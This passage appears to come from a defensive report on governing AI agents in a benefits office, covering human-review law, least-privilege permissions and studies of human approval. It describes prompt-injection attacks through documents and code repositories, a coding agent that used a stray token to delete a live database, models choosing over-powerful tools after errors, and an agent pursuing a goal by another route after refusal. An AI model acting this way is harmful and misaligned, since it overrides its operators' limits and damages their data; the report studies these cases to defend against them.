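The US Constitution can require more. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court held that the government must offer welfare recipients a hearing before it ends payments they need to live on. The Court later accepted less protection for disability benefits, so the requirement depends on the programme. Where *Goldberg* applies, claimants can appeal before they lose payments, which gives them much of the protection that a duty to decide would.

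Australian law instead addresses whether a computer's output legally counts as an official's decision. The Social Security (Administration) Act 1999 allows the head of the responsible department to arrange for computer programs to make decisions under that official's control, and treats those decisions as the official's own. The Migration Act contains a similar provision. A claimant can ask for a review of a computer's decision as if a person had made it, but has no general right to have a person make the initial decision.

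Where no such provision applies, the law is less clear. In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), a taxpayer relied on a computer-generated letter that appeared to release him from interest on his debt. Most of the judges held that the tax office had made no decision to release him, because no official had gone through the mental process of reaching one. The dissenting judge objected that this did not fit how automated government works. AI agents make this disagreement more important, because they can send a letter that no official has thought about but that looks exactly like a decision to the recipient.

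Robodebt showed that provisions of this kind do not make an unlawful method lawful. The Royal Commission recommended that the government consider a consistent legal framework for automation in government services, with a clear route to review, and a body to monitor and audit automated decisions. The Attorney-General's Department consulted on a framework in November 2024. From 10 December 2026, a separate change to privacy law requires agencies to describe in their privacy policies how they use computer programs in significant decisions. The change helps people find out about automation but does not put an official in charge of the decision.

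### When the official nearly always agrees

In the EU and the UK, a decision counts in law as made by a person only if that person's involvement was meaningful. An approval rate cannot establish whether it was. If the benefits agent recommends suspending 1,000 payments and officials approve 990, they may have studied every file and agreed with a good agent, or they may never have opened a file.

What officials do shows whether their involvement is meaningful. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* gives the example of a recruiter who uses a tool that ranks candidates. She goes through all the scores, profiles and interview answers, can consult other material such as CVs, and makes the final decision. The regulator considers her involvement meaningful. The law firm Ropes & Gray describes a harder case, in which a tool screens 500 CVs overnight and a manager glances at its shortlist of ten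 and invites everyone on it.

That manager may have made some sort of decision about the ten people, but hardly about the other 490, whose applications nobody read. A benefits office could make the same mistake by checking every suspension the agent recommends but not the claims it ranks as not worth an increase. A human has to be involved in the decisions about everyone who loses from the result, including the people the agent filters out.

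Another simple check is how much time staff have for each decision. An official who handles 400 recommendations in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each, which is too little to read a tenancy agreement and weigh a claimant's explanation. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which supervises the EU's own institutions, advises in its checklist that the effectiveness of oversight depends heavily on its design, and calls for more formal and robust processes where the risk is high (EDPS, 2026). An office would need to show that officials have the time, information and authority to disagree, and that they sometimes do.

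Near-automatic approval has different legal consequences in each jurisdiction. In the EU, the suspension becomes a solely automated decision, which is unlawful unless one of the three exceptions applies. In the UK, it usually remains lawful, but only if the office provides the safeguards, which it may have neglected because it believed a person was deciding. In Canada, the directive covered the system all along, and at level III or IV, approval without real review defeats the requirement that a person make the final decision. The 2024 proposal would also have departments record human overrides, making it easy to spot a year without any.

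The US memorandum covers an agent's recommendations whether or not a person oversees the decision. The agent's output is more clearly a principal basis for the decision when officials follow it closely. In Australia, if an official approves a suspension without really reviewing it, that matters less to who legally made the decision, because the computer could have made it validly. Under statutes that do not allow a computer to decide, the same approval might mean that the office has made no valid decision.

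All these tests concern how a decision was made. They do not measure how many wrong suspensions officials catch, so an office can meet the legal standard and still miss many of them.

### When no single step looks like the decision

An agent can also change someone's legal position through steps that each seem clerical. Suppose it marks an application as incomplete and asks for a bank statement. The letter goes to an old address and the deadline passes. The benefits system then closes the claim, so the claimant gets no money even though nobody refused the application.

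Canada's scope guide partly addresses this. It covers a system that makes "one or more decisions in a series" leading to the final one, but excludes calculations from published formulas and clerical checks that all mandatory fields are filled in. A department that classified each step separately might conclude that none came within the directive. But deciding whether a document is good enough takes judgement, so the agent's assessment of the bank statement should be covered even if a check for blank fields is not.

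Under EU and UK law, closing the claim is the obvious candidate for the decision, because it has the legal effect. If no person considers the case at that point, the decision is probably solely automated, even if an official approved the original letter. LOTI divides automated decision-making into processing personal data, profiling the person and making the decision. An organisation cannot rely too rigidly on this division, because under *SCHUFA* an early score can be the decision if everything later depends on it. An office should therefore trace its result back to the step that determined it.

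The US memorandum covers "actions" as well as decisions, so an agent's finding that an application is incomplete could be high-impact if it is the principal basis for closing the claim. Australian law is the hardest to apply to such steps. Its social security provision applies to decisions, and after *Pintarich* an office and a claimant could disagree about whether a particular automated step was a decision. This affects the claimant's appeal, because she normally needs a decision to challenge.

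A practical remedy is to have a person review the case just before the chain produces an adverse result. In this example, an official would check the file before the claim closed, notice that the letter had gone to an old address and extend the deadline. Reviewing every request for documents would take far more time and might still miss the problem, because the letter itself could be correct.

### The benefits agent's eight actions

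The rules mainly affect four of the agent's eight actions. The table shows how they apply to a national or federal benefits office. The law on a particular benefit may be stricter.

| Regime | Suspend a payment | Recommend a decision | Check documents and request more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | A person decides if the system is at level III or IV | Allowed, but a person makes the final decision at level III or IV | Allowed, but within the directive if it takes judgement |
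| EU | A person decides unless a law authorises automation with safeguards | Allowed if the official's own involvement is meaningful | Allowed, but a person decides before the claim closes unless a law authorises automation |
| UK | The agent may decide with safeguards, under tighter conditions if it uses health data | Allowed, but counts as an automated decision if the official adds nothing meaningful | Allowed, but the same safeguards apply if the claim closes automatically |
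| US | The agent may decide with oversight and appeal, but some programmes require a prior hearing | Allowed, and high-impact if it is a principal basis for the decision | Allowed, and high-impact if it is a principal basis for closing the claim |
| Australia | The agent may decide, and the law treats the decision as the official's | Allowed | Allowed, but it may be unclear what the claimant can appeal |

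The Australian entry for suspensions is based on the assumption that the agent is a computer program under the official's control. This is easy to show for software that follows fixed rules but harder for software that chooses its own steps, so an office would be unwise to rely on the provision without legal advice.

None of the five regimes generally requires a person to carry out the other four actions, which are reading a file, drafting a letter, updating an address and changing bank details. The office can leave them to software, though privacy law still requires it to keep the data secure and accurate. This fits the low severity ratings of reading and drafting. Changing bank details is rated high, but the law mostly treats it as clerical because it doesn't affect the claimant's entitlement. The office has to decide for itself whether to let the agent do this at all.

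## Limiting what the agent is able to do

The law mostly lets a benefits office decide whether an agent may change claimants' bank details, although one error can send someone's income to a stranger. The surest safeguard is to give the agent no way to change those details. Unlike review and monitoring, permission limits don't rely on anyone noticing a mistake. They use ordinary computer access controls, which block a forbidden request whatever led the model to make it.

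### An account of its own

The first step in limiting an agent is to give it its own account, with a named official who is accountable for it. The quickest way to connect an agent to a benefits system is to let it use a caseworker's login, but this gives it all of her rights. The office then can't restrict the agent without restricting her, and nobody can tell afterwards which of them changed a record.

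The Australian Signals Directorate and its five partner agencies recommend that each agent have its own cryptographic keys to prove its identity to other systems. The organisation should keep a register of its agents and refuse any agent or key that isn't on it. Keys that are shared between agents or never change are easier to steal, and a thief can use them to pose as a trusted agent. The Government of Canada adds that the organisation should pause, reassign or shut down an agent when its owner leaves, unless someone else formally takes it over.

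There is no settled government standard for agent identity yet, so agencies have to adapt the identity systems they already use for staff and software. In February 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a draft concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, which suggested a project to demonstrate how existing identity standards could apply to agents. According to Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents*, the paper's premise is that organisations should treat agents as identifiable entities, not as anonymous automation running under shared credentials. The paper drew over 600 formal responses, according to the programme entry for Galluzzo's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026), a conference talk on NIST's next steps scheduled for 10 November.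 In mid-2026 NIST was still asking on its project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, whether a demonstration or some other product would help most.

### Reading, tools and amounts

A new account should start with read-only access, and even that access needs limits. The six agencies give the example of a calendar bot that can see everyone's meetings when it needs only those of the person using it. Similarly, the benefits agent needs only the file of the claimant whose letter it is handling. To process a change of rent, it needs the tenancy agreement and the housing fields, but not the claimant's medical history. Withholding medical records also makes the office less likely to base a decision on health data by accident.

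Next, the office lists the tools the agent may use and blocks everything else. A list of forbidden tools would be weaker, because the agent could use any tool that nobody had thought to forbid. The six agencies recommend approving particular versions of tools and checking them regularly, since an update can add functions that the office never assessed.

Narrow tools make the list more useful. A general "update record" tool can change almost anything in a file, while a "correct rent" tool accepts only a case number, an amount and a date. Because the amount has its own field, ordinary software can also check it. Suppose the office caps rent changes at 100 a month, and a rent rises from 600 to 650. If the agent misreads the new rent as 950, the system refuses the change because 350 is over the cap. If the agent misreads it as 680, the change is within the cap and goes through.

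Caps on speed work similarly. The benefits agent sends about 2,000 requests for documents a week, or 50 an hour over a 40-hour week, so a cap of 60 an hour would rarely delay normal work. In the earlier example of a repeated mistake, the agent sent 300 letters an hour and staff took three working days to understand the first complaint. The cap would cut the number of letters sent in that time from 7,200 to at most 1,440, so far fewer people would receive a wrong one. It would not make the letters more accurate, and the office would build up a backlog in an unusually busy week.

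### Expiring credentials and repeated checks

Software proves it has permission to act by presenting a credential, usually a long string of characters called a token. Many tokens last for months or years, and anyone who copies one can use it until it expires. The six agencies recommend replacing them with credentials that expire when the job is complete. For high-impact actions, the agent should receive a credential only at the moment it needs one.

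In the benefits office, a caseworker assigns a letter to the agent, and a separate service issues a token that gives the agent access to the claimant's case for 15 minutes. An attacker who steals the token can access one file for a few minutes instead of every file for a year. The service must be outside the agent's control, or the agent could issue itself another token.

A permission can also become wrong before it expires. The six agencies describe a hypothetical customer-support agent that looks up account information. The organisation adds a third-party scheduling component without properly reviewing its permissions and gives it broad access at start-up. After an attacker takes over the component, the agent keeps relying on the stored approval and makes account changes that should each have needed a fresh check. The attacker then reaches the agents that handle billing and refunds because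 the organisation hasn't separated them properly.

The same thing can happen without an attacker. If a claimant gets a protected address at 11 o'clock, an agent whose permissions the office checked at 9 would still be able to open her file. The benefits system should therefore ask a central service to approve each request as it arrives. For a correction to the rent, the service would check:

1. Is this agent on the register, and is its token still valid?
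2. Does the token cover this claimant's case?
3. May the agent change this field?
4. Is the amount within the cap, and has the agent stayed below its hourly limit?

If any answer is no, or the service is unavailable, the system refuses the request and passes the case to a person. An outage could therefore delay the whole office, so the service needs to be as reliable as the benefits system.

Finally, the agent must not be able to change its own permissions, because an agent that can do so effectively has all of them. The ban has to cover indirect routes too, such as creating a new account, approving its own request or changing the file that stores the limits. Some agents can start other agents to handle parts of a task. The six agencies would allow them to pass on permissions only with approval, or with an expiry time and a record of who granted what.

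### A permission policy for the benefits agent

The limits fit on one page. The numbers below are invented, and an office would set its own based on the normal range of its cases.

| Subject | Rule |
|---|---|
| Identity | The agent uses its own account and never a staff login. The head of the changes team is its owner. |
| Cases | It works on one assigned case at a time. Staff handle claimants with protected addresses. |
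| Reading | It may read the letter, its enclosures, the housing and address fields, the current award and the office's rules. |
| Drafting | It may draft letters and recommendations, which go to the caseworker's queue. |
| Rent | It may enter a change of up to 100 a month. The award stays the same until an official confirms the new calculation. |
| Address | It may correct spelling within an existing address and propose a new address to the caseworker. |
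| Requests for documents | It may send the standard letter to the address on file, up to 60 an hour. |
| Forbidden actions | It has no tool for changing bank details, starting, suspending or stopping a payment, closing a claim, deleting a record or sending free text outside the office. |
| Credentials | Each token covers one case and expires at the end of the task or after 15 minutes. |
| Checks | The system checks every request and refuses it if it cannot complete the check. |
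| Changes to the policy | The owner and the security officer must both agree. The agent cannot edit the policy, its permissions or the log. |

The rule on rent lets the agent enter a new figure but not change what the claimant receives. In the first description of this agent, the next payment changed as soon as the agent entered the new rent. Recalculating an award is a decision about someone's entitlement, and in some countries a person has to make that decision.

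If the claimant's letter reports a rise in rent from 600 to 650, the agent can read the tenancy agreement, enter the figure and draft a reply without needing any other access. If an enclosure contains a hidden instruction to open a neighbour's file, the system refuses because the token covers only the claimant's case. A hidden instruction to enter 690 instead of 650 would succeed because 690 is within the cap. To catch it, the official who confirms the award would have to compare the figure with the agreement.

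### The confused deputy

In computer security, a confused deputy is a trusted program that someone with fewer rights tricks into using its rights for them. The six agencies illustrate this with the purchasing agent described earlier. The attacker who took over one of its minor tools had no right to approve payments, but used carefully worded requests to make the agent approve them. Each instruction came from an authorized account, so the finance system raised no alert.

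The attacker never needed to break into the finance system. Giving the agent its own account would not have helped, because the account worked as intended. A separate account can also make the problem worse. An agent using a junior caseworker's login can do only what she can do, but an agent with its own, broader account might do things for her that she isn't allowed to do herself. In the agencies' example of the deleted firewall logs, the employee who asked for the deletion was not one of the IT staff with special privileges. The deletion went through because the agent had the right to delete the logs and the system didn't check who was asking.

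One remedy is for each request to identify both the agent and the person it is working for, so that the system can allow only what both of them may do. This works for staff because the system already records their permissions. Claimants have no permissions there, so the office needs a rule for letters. The agent may use a letter as a source of facts about the sender's own case, but not as authorisation for an action.

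In an illustrative case from the Government of Canada, this rule fails when an agent scanning documents follows instructions inside one of them and exposes sensitive information. In the well-prepared version, staff test the agent before launch by trying to mislead it, and they design it to ignore instructions in documents. They convert its input to plain text, without links, scripts or macros, and let it scan only approved sources. If the agent behaves unusually, the run stops so that staff can review it before anything leaves the department.

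Some of these measures are stronger than others. Converting a document to plain text removes a malicious link, but a sentence in white type on a white page survives as ordinary text. An instruction to ignore such sentences depends on the model following it. The other limits in this case, such as read-only access and no external sharing by default, still work when the model has been fooled.

*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) cites a similar attack on a coding agent. The security company Invariant Labs reported in 2025 that an instruction in a public code repository could make such an agent read its user's private repositories and publish them. The attack works only if the agent reads untrusted material, has access to sensitive data, and can send information out or change something. Meta's "rule of two" for agents forbids combining all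 three in one session.

The benefits agent combines all three by design, since it reads strangers' letters, sees personal data and updates records. An office could divide the work between two agents. The first would read the letter and fill in a form with fixed fields, such as the new rent and its start date. The second would see the form and the claimant's record but never the letter. A field that accepts only a number would block a hidden command, though the number could still be false. This division follows the six agencies' advice to separate agents by function and control what passes between them. However, the second agent wouldn't receive any information the form had no field for, such as a sentence explaining that the claimant's flatmate is about to move out.

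### The PocketOS deletion

An agent can get around a careful policy if it finds a more powerful credential somewhere else. On 24 April 2026, Cursor, a coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 model, deleted the live database of PocketOS, which provides software to car rental companies. The founder, Jeremy Crane, described the incident the next day in a post on X, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, under the handle lifeof_jer.

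6abc's *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* reports that the agent was doing a routine task in a staging environment, a separate copy of a system for testing. The Daily WTF's *Empty Pockets* quotes Crane's explanation of what happened next. The agent looked for a token and found one in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it could also be used to delete databases at Railway, the company that hosted them. The agent deleted the database with one request, which took nine seconds. Crane's post, copied on Readwise, adds that Railway did not ask for confirmation and kept the backups in the same place as the data, so they were deleted too. The most recent backup he could recover was three months old.

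Crane blamed Railway for not warning customers how much such a token could do. Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab writes that the company offers four kinds of access, from broad to narrow. Railway's product announcement, *Undoable volume deletes* (2026), describes the token as account-scoped, the broadest kind. The Daily WTF criticised both the power of Railway's tokens and PocketOS's decision to store one with its code. The accounts agree that the token was long-lived, had far more power than its purpose required, and was kept where the agent could read it.

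Crane and Railway later said the data had been restored after about 30 hours of disruption. Railway also changed its system so that customers can undo such a deletion for 48 hours. This protects only against deletions and does not reduce what the token permits, although Abdelwahab concludes that the problem cannot happen again.

Afterwards the agent listed the safety rules it had broken. A model's explanation of its own behaviour is weak evidence of why it acted, but by Crane's account the agent had rules and they did not stop it. We can't tell from a single incident at a small company how often this happens, but the incident shows why a government office should search everything an agent can read, including old scripts and shared folders, for passwords and tokens before connecting the agent.

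### Studies of excess permissions

Excess permissions were common before AI agents. Parkinson and colleagues cite a 2023 Microsoft report on cloud systems, which found that accounts used only 1 per cent of the permissions they held. They also cite a 2022 study by Koishybayev and colleagues of 447,000 automated workflows on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, which found that 99.8 per cent had more permissions than they needed. Microsoft sells tools for managing permissions, so it has an interest in the first result, and neither study concerned AI agents or government offices. But both suggest that giving an agent the same permissions as an existing employee or program would usually give it much more than it needs.

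*When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) tested in simulation whether agents use more power than they need. The researchers wrote 544 tasks and gave the agent six tools for each, any of which could complete the task. Three were ordinary and three had broader powers, such as writing directly to a database and bypassing its checks. The first attempt with an ordinary tool failed with a temporary error, such as a lost connection, and the researchers counted how often an agent used a powerful tool before it had tried all three ordinary ones.

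Six of the eleven models did so in more than 30 per cent of tasks. The rate was 64.9 per cent for Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and below 10 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5. Errors made a large difference. GPT-5.2 chose a powerful tool straight away in only five tasks, but it chose one in 13 tasks after one ordinary tool had failed and in 35 after two had failed.

On the government tasks, the rates ranged from 3.2 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 58.7 per cent for Qwen3-8B. Yang and her colleagues suggest that models are more cautious in government and healthcare settings, but their government figures provide little support for this. DeepSeek-v3.2, for example, had a higher rate on government tasks than on business or coding tasks.

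Safety training did not reliably help. After training to refuse harmful requests, one model's score for harmful behaviour fell from 41.9 to 6.7 per cent, but its unnecessary use of powerful tools rose from 50.4 to 60.7 per cent. Training aimed at restraint worked better, and cut the rate of unnecessary use for Qwen3-8B to 27 per cent.

Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, then tested two simpler remedies on eight models, using the same tasks. They labelled each tool with its level of power, told the agent to prefer the least powerful tool that would work, or did both. The results for Qwen3.5-397B, one of the larger models, show that the choice of measure matters.

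| What the agent received | Used a powerful tool before trying all ordinary ones | Finished the task without any powerful tool |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 38.4% | 18.8% |
| Labels | 19.1% | 21.5% |
| Instruction | 9.9% | 39.5% |
| Both | 2.9% | 51.1% |

The labels halved early use of powerful tools, but mostly because the agent tried the ordinary tools first and then used a powerful one anyway, even though a second attempt with any ordinary tool would have worked. Together, the label and the instruction helped much more, but the model still failed to finish nearly half the tasks using only ordinary tools. Even with the best combination, five of the eight models left more than two-thirds of tasks unfinished or finished them with a powerful tool. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rarely used powerful tools, but it completed only 19.9 per cent of tasks without extra guidance, because it usually reported the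 errors and stopped, which would often be the right response in a benefits office.

These experiments used simulated tools and at most five steps, so their percentages don't predict an office's error rate. The models tested were also not the newest, as the second team used the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 only to draft the labels. Still, both experiments support removing the powerful tool as a simple precaution. If "correct rent" fails because the benefits system is busy, an agent that also has "update record" may well use that instead. Parkinson and colleagues likewise conclude that labels complement enforced limits but can't replace them.

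### A permitted action can still be wrong

Permission limits will not catch an agent that enters a rent of 650 when the correct figure is 680. An agent might also send a standard letter requesting a document to someone who has already supplied it. Some critics might conclude that permission limits give false comfort, since most everyday mistakes involve actions the agent is allowed to take.

That is a good reason not to rely on limits alone, but they still determine how large a permitted mistake can be. Under the policy above, if the agent gets a rent wrong, the error is limited in size, affects one case and doesn't change the award until an official confirms it. The agent can't stop payments, so the office doesn't have to watch for it stopping one by mistake. Staff still have to review or monitor for the remaining errors, but they can do so more carefully when fewer actions require it.

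### Old systems with broad roles

The policy depends on the benefits system being able to set separate permissions for changing rent and bank account details. Some older systems may offer only two roles, one for viewing cases and one for changing them. An agent with the second role could change everything a caseworker can. It is unclear how many government systems have this limitation, but an office can ask the people who maintain its own system.

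An office can put a small program between the agent and the old system. The program holds the broad credential, which the agent never sees, and offers only a few narrow operations such as "correct rent". The program checks the case, the field and the amount before passing a request on. This works only if the agent has no other way into the system. Parkinson and colleagues consider this the most demanding assumption behind their proposal, because tools can keep credentials that nobody has accounted for.

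An intermediate program also can't stop an old system from taking further actions on its own after it accepts a request. In the Government of Canada's ticketing system example, described at the start, forbidding the agent to use a "close" command was not enough, because other actions could close cases as a side effect. Before launch, staff should run each permitted action on a test copy of the system and compare the whole record before and after. If an action closes a case, they can change the setting, block the action or have the program stop the agent when a status changes.

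If none of this is possible, the agent can stay read-only and prepare changes for a caseworker to enter. The office saves less time than it hoped, but that may be better than giving an agent full access to a system that can't restrict it.

### Pressure for exceptions

Tight limits stop legitimate work as well as mistakes. If a landlord raises a rent by 120 and the system blocks the change, the claimant has to wait for a caseworker. After a few weeks, someone will propose raising the cap to 1,000 or temporarily giving the agent a general tool. Asking a person to approve each exception can also become a formality. Parkinson and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that users of its coding agent approved 93 per cent of permission requests. As with officials who approve nearly every suspension, the rate alone doesn't show how carefully those users checked.

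An office can make exceptions easy to grant but narrow. It might allow one larger rent change in one case, with a token that expires the same day and a record of who approved it. If staff need the same exception every week, the agent's owner can consider changing the policy after proper testing.

Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa propose a more elaborate version of this, called elastic least privilege. An agent starts with a few permissions and can temporarily borrow more, within a range set by its owner. Each borrowed permission uses up a budget at a certain rate:

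cost per minute = closeness to a forbidden combination × sum of (power × repetition)

In their example, the power of a permission is 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administration. The closeness factor is 1.5 when the agent has one of the three elements in the rule of two and 3 when it has two of them. The system refuses the third element however much budget remains. The repetition factor starts at 1 and grows when the agent makes many requests in a short time. The budget holds 600 units and refills at 5 units a minute. When the budget runs out, the agent loses everything it has borrowed.

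They illustrate this with a coding agent that has read a malicious instruction and asks for access to one more private repository every minute. Access to the first repository uses about 3.5 units of the agent's budget a minute, and by the eighth the total has risen to 49.3. The budget can't cover a ninth, and the agent loses access to the first eight when the budget runs out ten minutes later. The budget limits what the agent can read, but only a fixed ban stops its attempt to publish the private code, which would complete the forbidden combination.

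The example is a short simulation with settings chosen to show how the idea works. Parkinson and his co-authors present the idea as a research proposal, not as evidence that it works. A benefits office could adopt the simpler parts now, such as temporary permissions and fixed bans on dangerous combinations, but it should not expect a budget to make harmful actions safe. The researchers point out that a disclosure can happen in seconds, and they would either forbid actions whose misuse can't be undone or require approval each time.

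## Having a person approve an action first

Even with permission limits, the benefits office's agent may prepare actions that can harm a claimant if they are wrong. The agent may enter a new rent, for example, but an official has to confirm the recalculated award before the next payment changes. This protects the claimant only if the official notices a wrong figure. In two experiments from 2026, people who had to approve an agent's actions missed between a quarter and almost nine in ten of the harmful ones.

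### Who reviews, and what they see

The right reviewer depends on what could be wrong with the action. A caseworker can check a rent figure against a tenancy agreement. A specialist is needed to judge whether a claimant's stay abroad justifies suspending her payment, because that is a legal question. The claimant knows better than either of them when she moved and how much rent she pays.

In the GOV.UK prototypes that Downs describes, the citizen is the reviewer. His team studied people who act for others, such as carers, teachers and charity workers. At a Maggie's centre, which supports people with cancer, they saw staff delay action so that visitors had time to talk. The designers included a similar pause in their sketches by separating planning from doing. The user has a private chat that stays on her device and another that she shares with GOV.UK. She can pause or stop her plan at any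 point, and nothing starts until she swipes to confirm.

Downs reports no test of whether people who swipe also notice mistakes. A claimant can confirm facts about her own life, but she can't easily tell whether the office has applied its rules correctly, and a dishonest claimant would confirm a false rent figure. In the benefits office, a claimant's confirmation can add to an official's check but shouldn't replace it.

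A reviewer needs the evidence as well as the agent's summary of it. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a request that looks harmless by itself. A user tells an agent to send an auditor only the totals from some invoices. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the full invoice data into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks permission to send this file to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name is ordinary, so the user would have to know what the agent put in the file several steps earlier to see the problem.

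Hossain and his co-authors propose that an approval screen show the user's original restriction word for word, the exact action that will run, a single statement of its combined effect, and links to the records that support that statement. The details should come from the system's own records because a misled agent may describe its action wrongly. For a change of rent, the official would see the relevant page of the tenancy agreement, the old and new rents, and the effect on the next payment. Her approval would apply only to those figures, so the agent would have to ask again if it later changed the amount.

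The office could also have the official type in the rent from the agreement before the screen shows her the agent's figure, so that she has to read the agreement. This takes longer, and none of the experiments described below tested it.

Many current approval prompts show much less. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) studied 290 reports of agents damaging people's files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, users had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt was too uninformative to support a decision (some reports had both problems). A prompt might ask for permission to run a script without showing what the script would do to the user's files. The benefits office would make the same mistake if it asked an official to approve "process case 4417".

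### Time, refusal and silence

Comparing a rent with a tenancy agreement might take three minutes, while checking the grounds for a suspension could take half an hour. The office should time a few careful officials on real cases and base workloads on the results. If it bases them on the number of cases it wants to clear, officials may not have enough time to review each case properly.

The official must also be able to reject the action. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) surveys the choices that existing products offer reviewers. The simplest is to allow or deny an action. Some products let the reviewer edit the details before approving, or attach comments. Editing suits the benefits office, because an official who sees 690 on the screen and 650 in the agreement can correct the figure without sending the case back.

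After a person refuses an action, an agent can look for another way to reach its goal. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, describes an interviewee who refused several requests, then watched the agent carry on with a different approach and could no longer tell whether it was respecting the intended limit. If an official refuses to let the benefits agent send a letter, the system should therefore stop all work on that case until a person reopens it.

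One common but mistaken assumption about oversight, according to EDPS (2025), is that human operators have the authority to decide and suitable means to override the system. Permission to refuse also does little good if an official gets into trouble for using it. For example, if a manager asks for a written explanation of every refusal but not of approvals, approving is easier than refusing.

Finally, the office has to decide what happens when nobody answers. The table sets out possible rules for four of the agent's proposals.

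| Proposal | Who approves | What the reviewer sees | If nobody answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| New award after a rent change | Caseworker | The agreement, both rents and the new calculation | The old award continues, and a second official takes the case after two working days |
| New address | The claimant through her existing contact details, then a caseworker | Both addresses and the letter reporting the move | The old address stays, and a caseworker calls her |
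| Suspension of a payment | Specialist | The whole file, including evidence against suspension | The payment continues |
| Letter that departs from the standard text | Caseworker | The letter and the documents it mentions | The letter stays unsent, and the caseworker's manager gets a reminder |

In every row of the table, nothing changes if the reviewer doesn't respond. That is the safe outcome for a suspension, but a claimant whose rent has gone up receives too little while she waits. A request to increase an award therefore needs a second reviewer and a backdated payment.

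### Experiments with officials and other professionals

People who check a computer's output can make mistakes by following bad advice or by failing to look for something the output left out. Psychologists call both errors automation bias. If the benefits agent misreads a date and recommends a suspension, an official might approve it without checking. She might also never look for a doctor's note that the agent overlooked.

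This bias does not appear in every study. In experiments on public-sector decisions, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc gave participants a prediction of a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence. Participants were no more likely to follow the prediction when it came from an algorithm than when it came from a human expert. A second experiment also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants tended to follow a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, and the source of the prediction again made no significant difference.

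The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran a larger test with 1,411 professionals in human resources and banking in Italy and Germany (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*). The team first had 528 members of the public do arithmetic and play a game that measured whether they repaid money. It then trained AI models to predict how well each person had done. The "generic" models used gender and nationality, and in practice favoured men and Germans, while the "fair" models left both out.

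Each professional chose between two applicants 12 times, with advice from a fair model, advice from a generic model, or no advice. The researchers warned those who had the generic model that relying on it might lead them to discriminate, but the warning did not change how often they followed the advice. The professionals somewhat favoured women without AI but discriminated against women and Italians with the generic model, so their oversight did not remove the model's bias.

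However, even when the AI rated one applicant well above the other, participants chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time, according to the peer-reviewed paper *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. Gaudeul and her colleagues call this algorithm aversion, the opposite of automation bias. Most participants would have earned more by always following the AI's advice.

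These experiments measured bias, not the share of ordinary mistakes that a reviewer catches, and choosing someone to add up numbers differs greatly from deciding a benefit claim. Still, they show that a reviewer's frequent disagreement with the agent doesn't prove good oversight. An official might reject half of the agent's recommendations and still approve the ones that match her own prejudices.

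### Experiments with people approving an agent's actions

*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, published by the AI company Anthropic in August 2026, reports a test of people supervising the company's coding agent, Claude Code. A research firm gave 1,053 paid testers a coding task during which the agent regularly asked for permission to run commands. Once in each session, the firm replaced one of these prompts with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts.

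An official who checks one case every three minutes finishes her fiftieth after two and a half hours. Her miss rate from then on could be lower or higher than the testers' 95 per cent. The testers were working in a test environment, where a mistake could not damage anything of their own, and an official who knows that a family depends on a payment might take more care. But she might also miss more, because the planted commands were clearly dangerous to anyone who read them, while a wrong decision to suspend a payment can look reasonable. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to publish the result, because it was announcing an automated check that would replace most of the prompts.

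Hossain and his co-authors got much better results from 80 unpaid volunteers. Each volunteer used one of four approval screens to judge 12 actions, half of which broke the user's instructions.

| Study and screen | Harmful requests | Caught | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, ordinary permission prompt | One per session | 13.6% | Not reported |
| Hossain and colleagues, short description | 6 of 12 | 45.0% | 16.3 seconds |
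| Hossain and colleagues, exact details of the action | 6 of 12 | 56.7% | 23.4 seconds |
| Hossain and colleagues, instructions and full log added | 6 of 12 | 67.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| Hossain and colleagues, same facts linked into one statement | 6 of 12 | 75.8% | 33.2 seconds |

The studies probably differ largely because of how often requests were bad. On average, half the requests Hossain's volunteers saw were bad, which gave them good reason to stay alert, while Anthropic's testers saw only one bad request in a whole session. Officials in a benefits office where one request in a hundred is wrong are in a position closer to that of the testers, so 75.8 per cent is likely to be optimistic.

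More careful reviewers also refused more legitimate requests. The volunteers refused 8.3 per cent of legitimate requests when they saw the short description and 14.2 per cent when they saw the linked statement. If officials refused the benefits agent's 2,000 weekly requests for documents at the higher rate, they would hold up about 280 correct letters a week.

### How approval changes with experience

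Outside the experiment, Claude Code's users approve 97 per cent of permission prompts, according to Anthropic, compared with the 93 per cent that Parkinson and his colleagues cited from an earlier report. Most of the requests are probably harmless. Many users avoid the prompts altogether, and a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls the underlying problem approval fatigue, meaning that people who repeatedly click "approve" stop paying close attention to what they are approving.

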